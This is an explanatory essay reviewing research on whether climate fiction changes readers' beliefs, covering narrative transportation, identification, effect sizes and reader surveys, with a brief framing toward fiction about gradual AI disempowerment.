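# Does Climate Fiction Change Readers' Beliefs? The Evidence, and What It Predicts for Fiction About Gradual AI Disempowerment

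## What climate fiction is expected to do, and how an effect on readers is measured

Climate fiction, or cli-fi, covers novels, short stories, plays and films in which human-caused climate change is an explicit subject. Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behavior* (2012) is set in present-day Tennessee, and Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife* (2015) in a near-future Phoenix. Helen Phillips's *Hum*, which won the Climate Fiction Prize in 2026, follows a woman who loses her job to artificial intelligence in a world already damaged by climate change. The literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson points out that climate fiction appears in almost every genre, so he treats it as a category that cuts across genres rather than a branch of science fiction. In *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018), he writes that environmentalists could fairly ask as late as the mid-2000s why so few writers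 had touched the subject, but that ten years later there were too many titles to count.

Much of the interest in climate fiction comes from the hope that it influences readers. In 2013 the climatologist Judith Curry, quoted by Schneider-Mayerson, described fiction as a way to smuggle serious topics into readers' minds. The Climate Fiction Prize, which *Hum* won, is based on the similar idea that societies need better stories before they can grasp the threat of climate change and adopt the solutions (LoveReading, *Climate Fiction Prize announces 2026 shortlist*).

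The claim that climate fiction changes readers has several steps, and any one of them could fail even if the others hold. Climate change is hard to picture because it is slow and spread over the whole planet. A story makes it easier to picture by showing it happen to particular people in one place. Picturing the harm is supposed to make readers worry about it more, and that worry is supposed to lead them to support climate policy or take action themselves.

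The psychological idea behind the middle of the chain is construal level theory, which holds that people think about something more abstractly and in less detail when it feels distant. Something can feel distant because it is far off in time, far away in space, happening to unfamiliar people, or unlikely to happen. A novel about a family much like the reader's own, in a town the reader knows, a few years from now, makes its events feel closer in all four ways.

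Writers disagree about what readers most need to imagine. In Prospect's *The state of cli-fi*, the novelist Manda Scott argues that people cannot reach a future they cannot imagine, and that they already imagine dystopia too easily. Her novel *Any Human Power* (2024) tries to describe a way out. Such a book might change what readers think is possible without making them more worried, and a researcher who asked only about worry would miss that change.

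### Slow violence

The best-known account of why climate change is hard to tell stories about comes from Rob Nixon, a professor of English. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), Nixon used "slow violence" to mean harm that "occurs gradually and out of sight", such as toxic waste, deforestation and a warming climate, unlike the sudden, visible events people usually think of as violence. The victims are scattered over decades and continents, and most are not counted. For example, the United States exploded sixty-seven nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands in the 1940s and 1950s, and well into the 1980s women there were giving birth to children who lived only a few hours. Nixon writes that such disasters "star nobody". Politicians put off dealing with them because the reward for acting will come during somebody else's term. Nixon therefore asked writers to find images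 and plots that give a formless threat some dramatic urgency.

A plot needs events, people who cause them and an ending, and slow violence is short of all three. A writer can make a gradual harm vivid by speeding it up, but readers may then fear the flood in the story and not the process behind it. *On the Limits of Empirical Ecocriticism* (Lahtinen and Löytty, 2024) describes climate fiction as an attempt to put the consequences of slow violence into narrative. It also reports a related worry among critics, that films in which a hero saves the world may leave audiences feeling safer than they should.

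The same question now arises for fiction about AI, because one proposed risk, gradual disempowerment, is also slow and has no villain. People would lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replaced them. The hope that novels will make this prospect imaginable depends on the same chain of effects, which researchers have so far tested much more fully on climate stories.

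### From assumption to test

Ecocriticism, the study of literature and the environment, largely assumed from its beginnings in the 1990s that stories influence readers. Some ecocritics objected that critics should not judge novels as if they were campaign material. Few on either side collected evidence from readers. When Schneider-Mayerson began his survey, he found only one earlier empirical study of the influence of environmental fiction, and it was about animal welfare. He used the term "empirical ecocriticism" for the study of environmental stories through surveys, interviews and experiments with audiences.

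Five years later, the essay collection *Empirical Ecocriticism* (Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues, 2023) set out a programme for the field. Its introduction starts from the fact that reports and pamphlets had moved the public less than their writers hoped, and attributes this to three obstacles. Many people pay no attention to environmental messages, many who do cannot connect planetary processes with anything they can perceive, and sceptics who understand the message look for its weak points. Stories seemed promising against each obstacle because they hold attention, they put events into a form people already use to make sense of their lives, and a reader absorbed in a story (psychologists call this "transportation") may argue with it less.

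The editors rightly present this as a reason to run tests. They want literary scholars, who know a great deal about genre and narrative voice but seldom test their claims, to work with social scientists, who test claims but tend to ignore the form of a text. They also say openly that they want social change and hope their results will help storytellers bring it about. Many of the people doing this research would like to find that climate fiction changes readers' beliefs, but to their credit they chose methods that can also find no effect.

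### Six different things a story might change

"Changing minds" can mean at least six things, and writers on climate fiction often shift between them. In the table below, the questions on knowledge and belief paraphrase a national survey by Yale and George Mason universities, and the question on worry comes from a short questionnaire by the same universities. The last three rows are illustrations.

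| Outcome | What a researcher might ask or record |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do most scientists think global warming is happening? |
| Belief | If global warming is happening, what is causing it? |
| Worry | How worried are you about global warming? |
| Policy support | Do you favour or oppose a tax on carbon emissions? |
| Intention | Do you plan to contact an elected official about it this year? |
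| Observed behaviour | Does the participant give part of the study payment to a climate charity? |

Knowledge and belief are easy to confuse, but a person can know what scientists think and still disagree with them. According to the National Center for Science Education's summary, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 58% of Americans in April 2026 correctly said that most scientists think global warming is happening, which is a measure of knowledge. A nearly equal share, 59%, said that human activities are the main cause, which is a measure of belief.

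For the measures further down the table, giving an answer is easier than acting on it. Anyone can tick a box for "I plan to", but a donation costs money, so a researcher learns more by watching whether participants donate than by asking whether they would. Even an observed donation is a single act on a single day, prompted by the study itself.

American surveys show how far these outcomes come apart in the same person. Researchers at Yale and George Mason sorted the public into six groups, the "Six Americas", on the basis of a national survey in 2008. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming's Six Americas* describes them as follows:

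- Alarmed: convinced that global warming is happening, human-caused and urgent, and strongly in favour of climate policy. Most do not know what they or anyone else can do about it.
- Concerned: convinced that it is a serious human-caused threat, and in favour of climate policy, but inclined to think the effects are far off, so other issues come first.
- Cautious: undecided about whether it is happening, what causes it and how serious it is.
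- Disengaged: people who know little about the subject and rarely or never hear of it.
- Doubtful: inclined to think that it is not happening or is a natural cycle, and not much interested.
- Dismissive: convinced that it is not happening or not a threat, and mostly believers in a conspiracy theory about it.

The Alarmed already believe in climate change, worry about it and support climate policy. Many of them lack an efficacy belief, the belief that their own action, or action by citizens together, can make a difference. A frightening novel can add little to their concern, but one that showed people doing something useful might help. The Concerned hold the right beliefs but see the problem as distant, which vivid fiction should in theory change. *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, 2024) put the two groups together at 54% of Americans, and the Alarmed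 alone at 26%, up from 15% ten years before. The same researchers found that the Alarmed and Concerned mostly want to learn about solutions, while the Cautious and Doubtful want to know about causes and evidence, so one book is unlikely to serve both audiences.

Researchers can place a person in one of the six groups by asking four questions: how important global warming is to them, how worried they are about it, how much they think it will harm them personally, and how much they think it will harm future generations. These questions all concern worry and perceived risk, so if participants move from Cautious to Concerned after reading a story, the story has changed how threatened they feel, but it is still unknown whether they will vote or spend differently.

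### Why asking readers is not enough

The simplest way to study climate fiction is to survey people who have read it. A survey can show who the readers are, what they remember feeling and how they believe the book affected them, in more detail than any other method. But it relies on readers describing themselves accurately, and Schneider-Mayerson concedes that they can be mistaken about their own experience or unaware of an effect.

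Self-selection is a harder problem, because people choose what they read. Shoppers can recognize most climate novels from the back cover, so those who think climate change is a hoax can avoid them. Readers may therefore differ from non-readers before they start reading.

Readers and non-readers of a novel can differ widely in their views even if the novel changes nobody's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worried about climate change, and that 30% of the worried half and 10% of the other half read a certain novel, which has no effect on anyone. Of its 200 readers, 150 (75%) are worried, compared with 350 (44%) of the 800 non-readers. A survey would therefore find a gap of 31 percentage points between the two groups. Researchers can adjust for age, education or politics if they have asked about them, but they cannot adjust for a difference they did not measure.

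An experiment removes the problem because participants don't choose what they read. The researcher randomly assigns each person to read either the climate story or a control story, which should be of similar length and unrelated to climate. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, in their politics, their anxiety, and even traits that nobody has measured. Both groups then spend the same time reading and answer the same questions. If the climate group ends up more worried, by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference.

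Comparing readers of a climate story with a control group that reads an unrelated story tests whether the climate story has any effect. Giving the control group a factual article about climate change instead tests whether the story has more effect than the facts would. Readers who answer questions immediately after finishing the story do so when their feelings are strongest, and perhaps also when they can most easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Researchers can check for both problems through delayed measurement, which means asking the same people the same questions again days or weeks later.

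A limitation of random assignment is that it measures a story's effect on people who were handed it, including many who would never have bought it. A survey of actual readers is better for describing the people a book reaches. A novel might work well on the Cautious in an experiment but have almost no Cautious readers outside one.

### How big is a small effect?

Studies use different questions and different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is the effect size *d*:

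*d* = (average of the story group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose participants rate their worry from 1 to 7, the control group averages 4.0, the story group averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *d* is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2.

At *d* = 0.2, about 58% of the story group score above the control group's median, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The 58% comes from a table in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for education researchers, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The average would be the same whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a long way, so the figure does not mean that the story changed the minds of eight people in every hundred.

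By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) recounts that Cohen compared 0.2 to the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old American girls. A difference of 0.5, roughly that between girls of 14 and 18, is visible to the naked eye. Coe argues that in schools even an effect of 0.1 could be valuable if the change were inexpensive, reached every pupil and built up over time. Defenders of climate fiction can make a similar argument about a popular novel, provided that the effect lasts and the book reaches people whose beliefs could still change.

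An effect size is also different from statistical significance, which is about whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference. Significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a trivial difference can be significant in a large study, and a useful one can fail to reach significance in a small study.

The same shift in answers can also produce a different *d* in different studies, because the standard deviation depends on who took part. People who already agree with one another give similar answers. If the experiment above had recruited only such people, and the standard deviation had been 1.0 instead of 1.5, the same shift of 0.3 points on the worry scale would have given *d* = 0.3 instead of 0.2.

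## How a story could change what a reader believes

An effect size measures how much a story changed readers' beliefs, but not how. Which explanation is right matters to anyone choosing or writing a climate story. If stories persuade by absorbing readers, the most gripping novel should change the most minds. If readers instead adopt the views of a character they side with, the choice of hero matters more than the suspense.

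### Transportation

The most studied explanation is transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses sight of part of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned this comparison into a testable theory. They defined transportation as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, focused on the events of the story, and suggested three ways it might change beliefs. Absorbed readers are less able and less inclined to dispute what the story implies. Vivid events also feel a little like first-hand experience, from which people form strong attitudes. And readers grow attached to the characters, so what happens to those characters has more influence on what readers believe.

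To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote fifteen statements, which readers rate on a seven-point scale after finishing the story. Total scores run from 15 to 105. The statements include:

- "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."
- "The narrative affected me emotionally."
- "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative." (Agreement lowers the score.)
- "While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Katie."

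In "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story implies, without arguing, that such attacks are common, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read it, and the more absorbed half thought stabbings more frequent than the less absorbed half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The more absorbed readers' other answers were also closer to what the story implies, though less reliably. When Green and Brock combined this experiment with two more that used the same story, all four of their belief measures showed a significant difference.

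Everyone in these three experiments read about Katie's murder, so the results compare more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones and don't measure how the story affected readers as a whole.

Later research has also revised the original theory that absorbed readers lose touch with real-world facts. In newer studies described in *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), attention rose and fell during a story, and the more absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world. That is encouraging for climate fiction, which needs readers to connect the plot with their own lives. But Green and Appel add that a reader whose experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed in it. This might happen to a reader of climate fiction who has noticed no unusual weather.

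### Identification

Identification, unlike transportation, concerns one character rather than the whole story. The reader temporarily takes on that character's point of view and goals. Someone who would skip an article about drought may read a whole novel hoping a farmer's well holds out, and may come away more worried about drought.

Transportation and identification usually occur together. In *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018), 77 people read or watched excerpts from Disney stories, and the correlation between the two was 0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two measures do not rise or fall together. But an experiment can change one without changing the other. In *Understanding audience involvement*, giving viewers favourable or unfavourable information about a film's hero changed how far they identified with him but not their transportation. Changing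 the time at which his deeds took place affected transportation but not identification.

Identification can also drive readers further apart. For *The tempering effect of transportation*, researchers wrote a story with two protagonists on opposite sides of a controversy. Readers who identified with the character they already agreed with tended to become more extreme, while those who identified with the opponent became more moderate. A climate novel with a likeable activist and a likeable sceptic could therefore polarise its audience if readers identified with the character on their own side.

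Most of this research relies on readers' self-reports after reading a story, and Tukachinsky Forster's *Character Engagement and Identification* notes growing doubts about whether such reports are valid.

### Counter-arguing and the fictional frame

Counter-arguing means thinking of objections to a message. A person who reads that carbon taxes work can immediately think of a reason they don't, but a story about a farmer's well contains no explicit claim to dispute.

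Psychologists usually study counter-arguing by asking people to list their thoughts and sorting these into favourable and unfavourable. This failed with the story "Murder at the Mall", because students wrote things like "Horrifying", which couldn't be sorted that way. In their second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock instead asked readers to go back and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about four on average, and the less absorbed half circled more than ten. This fits the theory that absorption reduces counter-arguing, but finding the story implausible may instead have kept some readers from becoming absorbed.

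*Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which Ratcliff and Sun (2020) pooled the results of many studies. On average, stories provoked slightly less counter-arguing than messages without a story (a correlation of −0.13), but results varied widely. Xu and colleagues' own experiments suggest how much results can vary. They wrote a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, and a 521-word message that made the same case for public spending without characters or plot. They randomly assigned people in three separate samples to one or the other.

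| Sample | Story's effect on transportation | Story's effect on counter-arguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 American adults | Lower (*d* = 0.12) | Higher (*d* = 0.16) |
| 297 state legislators | No difference | Higher (*d* = 0.32) |
| 500 users of an online research site | Higher (*d* = 0.34) | No difference |

Only the third sample's results came close to what the theory predicts. It was a convenience sample, the kind most research on stories uses. It was also the only one surveyed after the pandemic had closed schools and childcare centres, which may partly explain why its results differed. The first sample's results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Among adults who had opposed the childcare policies beforehand, the story raised support more than the plain message did, even though the sample as a whole found the story less absorbing and argued with it more. Among the legislators,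 the story backfired, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies.

A related idea is that fiction in particular makes readers less critical. People read novels for enjoyment, and nobody asks them to agree with the book. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. A reader enjoying a story has little reason to make that effort.

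To test whether it matters if a story is labelled fact or fiction, Green and Brock told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. In the third experiment, they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made no consistent difference to absorption or beliefs. Many students misremembered the label, so in a fourth experiment, with a new story, Green and Brock made students confirm it before they began reading. The story again had the same effect whether it was labelled fact or fiction.

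Readers evidently do not discount a story because it is fiction. But the result does not support the stronger claim that fiction gets past defences that a true account would trigger. If it did, labelling the story as fiction should have increased its effect, which did not happen. The students also had no reason to suspect that anyone wanted to change their minds about psychiatric patients, whereas a climate novel's cover usually reveals its subject, so a sceptic may be on guard before starting to read.

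### Making climate change feel close and easy to picture

The explanations so far would apply to a story on any subject. Two others address why climate change is hard to imagine.

Construal level theory suggests that a story's detail will make climate change feel close. A novel can describe a bedroom too hot to sleep in next August, where a report may refer to "climate impacts" in 2080. Readers who feel the threat is close should then be more willing to act, but the theory also gives a reason to doubt this. According to the theory, people think more about why to do something when it feels distant, and more about how to do it, including the expense and effort, when it feels close. A reader who feels that climate change is close may therefore think more about the price of a heat pump than about the reasons for buying one.

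Some evidence about the role of distance is also discouraging. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientific Storytelling for the Current Climate* describes one research team's attempts to find climate stories that work. In two studies, the team added photographs of plants and animals to survey questions and to a text about biodiversity. The photographs led people to value biodiversity more and could also lead them to donate more to environmental causes. The researchers suspected that the photographs had made the problem feel less distant, but found "zero support" for this. The photographs also produced more negative emotion than the text alone, which may be why they worked. Photographs are not stories, but the result shows that vivid material can influence people without making a problem feel nearer. The same team spent much of the pandemic trying, without success, to get online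 participants to take the perspective of characters in climate predicaments.

The other explanation is the simulation heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1982. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. A reader who has followed a fictional city from its first dry summer to the queues for water can replay that sequence, and may then think it more likely. Green and Brock's finding that absorbed readers thought stabbings were more frequent is consistent with this explanation.

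How easily people can picture an event is a poor guide to how likely it is, though. A drought followed by riots cannot be more likely than a drought, because it includes a drought, but the riots may make the scenario easier to picture. A novel could therefore raise a reader's estimate of the likelihood of one dramatic catastrophe without changing their understanding of gradual warming.

### What goes with transportation

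Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to find out what causes transportation, or absorption in a story, and what follows from it. Their main results are correlations with transportation, and they adjusted these upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

| | Measure | Correlation with transportation |
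|---|---|---|
| The story | Characters readers can identify with | 0.20 |
| | A plot readers can picture | 0.29 |
| | Events that seem as if they could happen | 0.27 |
| The reader | Familiarity with the topic or genre | 0.21 |
| | Attention to the story | 0.29 |
| | General tendency to become absorbed | 0.30 |
| | More education | 0.10 |
| | Being female | 0.15 |
| | Age | 0.00 |
| Responses | Emotions in line with the story | 0.57 |
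| | Critical thoughts | −0.20 |
| | Thoughts about the story's characters and events | 0.20 |
| | Beliefs in line with the story | 0.26 |
| | Attitudes in line with the story | 0.44 |
| | Intentions in line with the story | 0.31 |

For climate fiction, the most relevant figure is the correlation of 0.26 between absorption and beliefs. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 7%. Absorption correlates more strongly with emotional response, at 0.57, but the transportation scale used to measure absorption includes a statement that the story affected the reader emotionally, so the two measures overlap. Absorption also correlates more strongly with attitudes, at 0.44, but van Laer and colleagues define attitudes as evaluations of the story's plot, so part of that correlation may mean only that absorbed readers liked what they read.

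The average correlation between transportation and its supposed results also varied with the questionnaire. It was 0.34 in studies that used Green and Brock's scale and 0.56 in the few that used other scales. Van Laer and colleagues suspect that most of those few studies put people in a good mood by first asking them about positive feelings. The researchers had too little data to draw conclusions about actual behaviour.

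Xu and colleagues report that a newer meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun found a correlation of −0.15 between transportation and resistance to persuasion, slightly weaker than van Laer and colleagues' figure for critical thoughts. The theory also assumes that stories are more absorbing than other kinds of message, but Xu and colleagues point out that nobody had yet published an average for that difference.

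### Does absorption cause the change?

Van Laer and colleagues write of the "consequences" of transportation, but a correlation between absorption and agreement does not show which came first. Absorption may have changed readers' beliefs, or readers who already held those beliefs may have become absorbed more easily. Van Laer and colleagues cite a study in which registered organ donors became more absorbed in television storylines about organ donation than non-donors did. Similarly, readers who are already alarmed about the climate might be more gripped by a climate novel than other readers are.

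Randomly assigning the story does not settle the matter. In a typical experiment, researchers randomise who reads which text, measure absorption afterwards, and then run a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the story's effect passed through absorption:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the story's effect on absorption, and *b* is the difference in belief associated with one extra point of absorption among people who read the same text. In Xu and colleagues' sample of American adults, *a* was −0.13 and *b* was 0.13, so the indirect effect on support for the childcare policies, *a* × *b*, was about −0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The same calculation for counter-arguing gives 0.21 × −0.69, or about −0.15.

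Random assignment to the story makes *a* trustworthy, but not *b*, because people's level of absorption was not assigned. Prior agreement could account for all of *b*, as could a trait such as empathy that made people both more absorbed and readier to agree. In that same sample, absorption had a correlation of 0.42 with support for the policies, even though the story reduced absorption. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the story persuaded people by absorbing them, which cannot be right because it made them less absorbed.

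Measuring beliefs well before people read the story partly addresses this problem. Green and Brock did so with 50 students, five to nine weeks beforehand. The students' earlier beliefs did not significantly predict how absorbed they became, but absorption did predict how far some of their beliefs changed. This counts against the simplest version of the reverse explanation. However, the sample was small, and few students tie their political identity to the supervision of psychiatric patients the way many Americans tie theirs to climate change.

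A full test would randomise absorption as well as the story. Half the participants would read a climate story and half an unrelated one, and researchers would randomly assign some people in each half to conditions that favoured absorption. If climate stories change beliefs by absorbing readers, the difference in beliefs between the two story groups should be larger under those conditions. The unrelated story is needed because the reading conditions alone might change people's answers. It is hard to find conditions that alter absorption without also altering comprehension, mood or liking for the hero.

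Green and Brock found it hard to change how absorbed readers were. In their second experiment, they asked some students to read like an actor preparing to play Katie's sister, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The students looking for difficult words were less absorbed, but the difference could have been due to chance, and several said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten the task. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the acting instructions had no effect.

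The fourth experiment used a milder story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg and neither will harm the other. This time, hunting for difficult words lowered the average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0. Students who hunted for words also agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86 for ordinary readers (about *d* = 0.3). Students who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50. This is evidence that transportation plays a causal role, but it is fragile. The students who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant. It remained significant after an adjustment based on the thoughts students had listed.

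Isberner and colleagues instead had 56 people read either a glowing or a poor review of *The Butterfly Circus*, a short film about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star, and then watch the film. The glowing review made viewers more absorbed, and it raised their belief that they control events in their own lives by 0.28 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.06 among those who read the poor review. Confidence in coping with difficult situations, which the film should also have raised, rose by almost the same small amount in both groups. The glowing review also increased identification, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of absorption and identification. The enthusiastic companion in *How Co-Viewing Affects Attitudes* also affected both. Isberner and colleagues list earlier studies in which the manipulation failed, or changed absorption but not beliefs, and they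 conclude that no method yet works reliably.

The second study in *The tempering effect of transportation* is closer to climate change because its subject was controversial. Manipulating how absorbed readers were in the story made their existing attitudes more moderate. But the story presented both sides, so this is different from persuading readers to take one side.

Absorption in a story probably makes it more persuasive, but the experimental support is a handful of studies with mixed results, none of them about climate change. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read a climate story can still show whether the story changed their beliefs, whether or not absorption was the cause. There is much weaker evidence that a more gripping version would change them more.

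## Surveys of people who had read climate novels

The first study of people who had read climate fiction was a survey Schneider-Mayerson ran in September 2016. He recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and accepted only those who said they had read at least one of nineteen works of climate fiction. His results cover the 161 respondents who lived in the United States.

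He chose the nineteen works by how often articles about climate fiction mentioned them, how many Goodreads users had reviewed them, and whether scholars and critics recommended them. They had little in common beyond their subject. *Flight Behavior* is a realist novel, Ian McEwan's *Solar* is a satire, and Matthew Glass's *Ultimatum* is a thriller about climate negotiations between China and the United States. *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is a mock history narrated by a Chinese scholar in the distant future.

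Each respondent picked one book and answered seven open questions. Six were about the book: why they had read it, how they would describe it, what happens in it, what lesson, if any, they took from it, how it made them feel, and whether they had discussed it with anyone. The seventh was about their occupation. Schneider-Mayerson also asked a random sample of 205 American Mechanical Turk users his demographic questions, to see how readers differed from the site's users in general.

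The question about the plot doubled as a check that people had read the book. Schneider-Mayerson searched for parts of the answers on Google and removed anyone who had copied a description from a website. This would not catch anyone who paraphrased a blurb, and his results suggest that a few people may have done so. About nine respondents said they had read Clara Hume's *Back to the Garden*, the same number as for *The Water Knife*. But in August 2017 *Back to the Garden* had 31 ratings on Goodreads and *The Water Knife* had more than 14,000. Three respondents said they had read Daniel Kramb's *From Here*, which had a single rating. Goodreads is only a rough guide to a book's readership, but the payment gave people a reason to say they had read a book when they hadn't.

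### Who reads climate fiction

| | Readers of climate fiction (161) | Mechanical Turk users (205) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Concerned about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 72.3% | 57.4% |

The readers were younger and more liberal than other users of the site, who were themselves younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. But only half of the readers called themselves liberal, and Schneider-Mayerson takes this as a sign that climate fiction reaches more than just liberals. Nearly three quarters of the readers were concerned about climate change, about 15 percentage points more than in the comparison sample. Because the samples were small, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 25 points.

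Because Mechanical Turk users are not typical Americans, Schneider-Mayerson tried to estimate how many climate fiction readers in the whole country were concerned. Dividing 72.3 by 57.4 gives 1.26, so concerned people were 1.26 times as common among the readers as in the comparison sample. In Gallup polls from around that time, an average of 64% of Americans were concerned. He multiplied the two:

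64% × (72.3 ÷ 57.4) = 80.6%

He concluded that 80.6% of Americans who had read a work of climate fiction were concerned about climate change. This estimate relies on the untested assumption that concern increases the likelihood of reading climate fiction as much for Americans in general as for Mechanical Turk users.

Even if the assumption holds, the figure is slightly too high. The same method gives the share of readers who were *not* concerned as 36% × (27.7 ÷ 42.6), or 23.4%, so the two shares add up to 104%. Scaling them to 100% lowers the concerned share to about 77.5%. The same correction is larger for age, where it raises Schneider-Mayerson's estimate of the share of American climate fiction readers who were between 18 and 34 from 37.7% to about 44%.

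Either way, American readers of climate fiction were probably more concerned about climate change than other Americans. But self-selection alone could account for the whole gap if concerned people were about twice as likely as others to read a climate novel. Among 1,000 people like those in the comparison sample, 574 would be concerned and 426 would not. If 20% of the concerned and 10.3% of the others read a climate novel, and nobody's opinion changed, there would be about 115 concerned readers and 44 unconcerned ones. The concerned share would then be 72.3%, the same as Schneider-Mayerson found.

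If, instead, concern had played no part in who read the books, 42.6% of the readers would have been unconcerned beforehand, and the books would have had to win over about a third of them to bring the figure down to 27.7%. An effect that large would be surprising, given the small to medium effects that Schneider-Mayerson and his colleagues later found in an experiment with climate short stories. Schneider-Mayerson also thinks many readers were probably already concerned, since they leaned liberal. Lahtinen and Löytty note that the literary scholar Suzanne Keen raised a similar doubt about fiction and empathy, since reading may make people more empathetic or empathetic people may become good readers.

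Schneider-Mayerson also asked respondents how they had come to read the book, allowing more than one answer. The most common answer was a personal recommendation (44.1%), and 26.7% had seen a good review. Only 2.5% had read it for a class, so teachers' accounts of how students respond to climate novels describe an unusual group of readers. Twelve of the fourteen respondents who answered questions about *Flight Behavior* had bought it partly because they had read Kingsolver's earlier books.

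### Would people who avoid the subject prefer a novel?

Climate information fails to reach sceptics, and also some people who accept that climate change is dangerous but avoid news about it because it upsets them. A novel might suit this second group better, since people read novels for pleasure and can remind themselves that the events are invented. *Approaching climate change through fiction?* (Winkler and Appel, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments in Germany, with 157 and 506 people.

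Participants first filled in a questionnaire about how they cope with threats, which describes eight unpleasant situations, such as being driven by a reckless driver or having to give a talk, and lists ten possible reactions to each. In the driving example, trying to relax and not look at the road scores a point for avoidance, and watching the driver and the street closely scores a point for vigilance. Participants then read the blurbs of ten real books on climate and the environment, five fiction and five non-fiction, each labelled as such, and rated their interest in each book from 1 to 6.

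People who scored higher on avoidance were less interested in the books overall. In the second experiment, people one standard deviation above average in avoidance rated the books about 0.2 points lower than the average person. Most people preferred non-fiction, but the preference was weaker among avoiders. The table shows how many points higher non-fiction scored than fiction. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

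| Tendency to avoid threats | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.16 |

The gap narrowed because avoiders lost interest in non-fiction faster than in fiction. They were no keener on climate fiction than other people, and in the second experiment they were less keen. Winkler and Appel's abstract reports that highly avoidant people showed no preference between the two, but in the larger experiment that was true only of people whose avoidance was about 1.4 standard deviations or more above average.

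Winkler and Appel had also expected vigilant people to be more interested in climate books, but in both experiments vigilant people were less interested. The exception was people who scored high on vigilance about threats to their self-image, such as embarrassment during a talk, who preferred non-fiction to fiction more strongly. Winkler and Appel suggest that these people may turn to non-fiction because they want to act responsibly, which few people expect a novel to help with.

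These results give little support to the hope that fiction will reach people the news does not. But they measure interest in a blurb, and people often express interest in books they never read. The fiction blurbs tended to describe looming catastrophe, and Winkler and Appel suspect that this put some people off. They would like climate change to appear in novels and television dramas that are mainly about something else. Schneider-Mayerson, in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, similarly advises against marketing such stories as climate fiction if the aim is to reach people who aren't already interested. Neither the survey nor the two experiments tested that strategy.

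### What readers said the books had done

Most of the 161 readers told Schneider-Mayerson that the book had helped them imagine a future with a changed climate. An IT administrator in Tennessee already knew the science, but said it had been "more theoretical" to him before he read *The Collapse of Western Civilization*. Six years after reading *Ultimatum*, a nurse in Florida still remembered strong images of land lost to the sea and people living on higher ground. A teacher in North Carolina said that *Flight Behavior* had not really changed her opinion, since she already thought climate change was serious, but that it had given her a concrete example of what could happen.

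These accounts fit the idea that stories make climate change easier to picture, and some also fit the simulation heuristic. A conservative librarian in Connecticut said that reading about the events in Saci Lloyd's *The Carbon Diaries: 2015*, a novel about carbon rationing in Britain, made them seem "more possible". A few readers also noticed that the harm was slow. A man in Pennsylvania said that Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* showed him that a terrifying future need not be apocalyptic and could be a "slow loss of survival tools, basic needs, life, food and water".

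A judicial clerk in Tennessee said that Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* had made him think on a deeper level about gradual change. He then said that the oceans were warming by a degree each year and might be ten degrees warmer in ten years. The actual rate is a fraction of a degree per decade. The novel may have raised his concern while leaving a large error in place, or even encouraging it.

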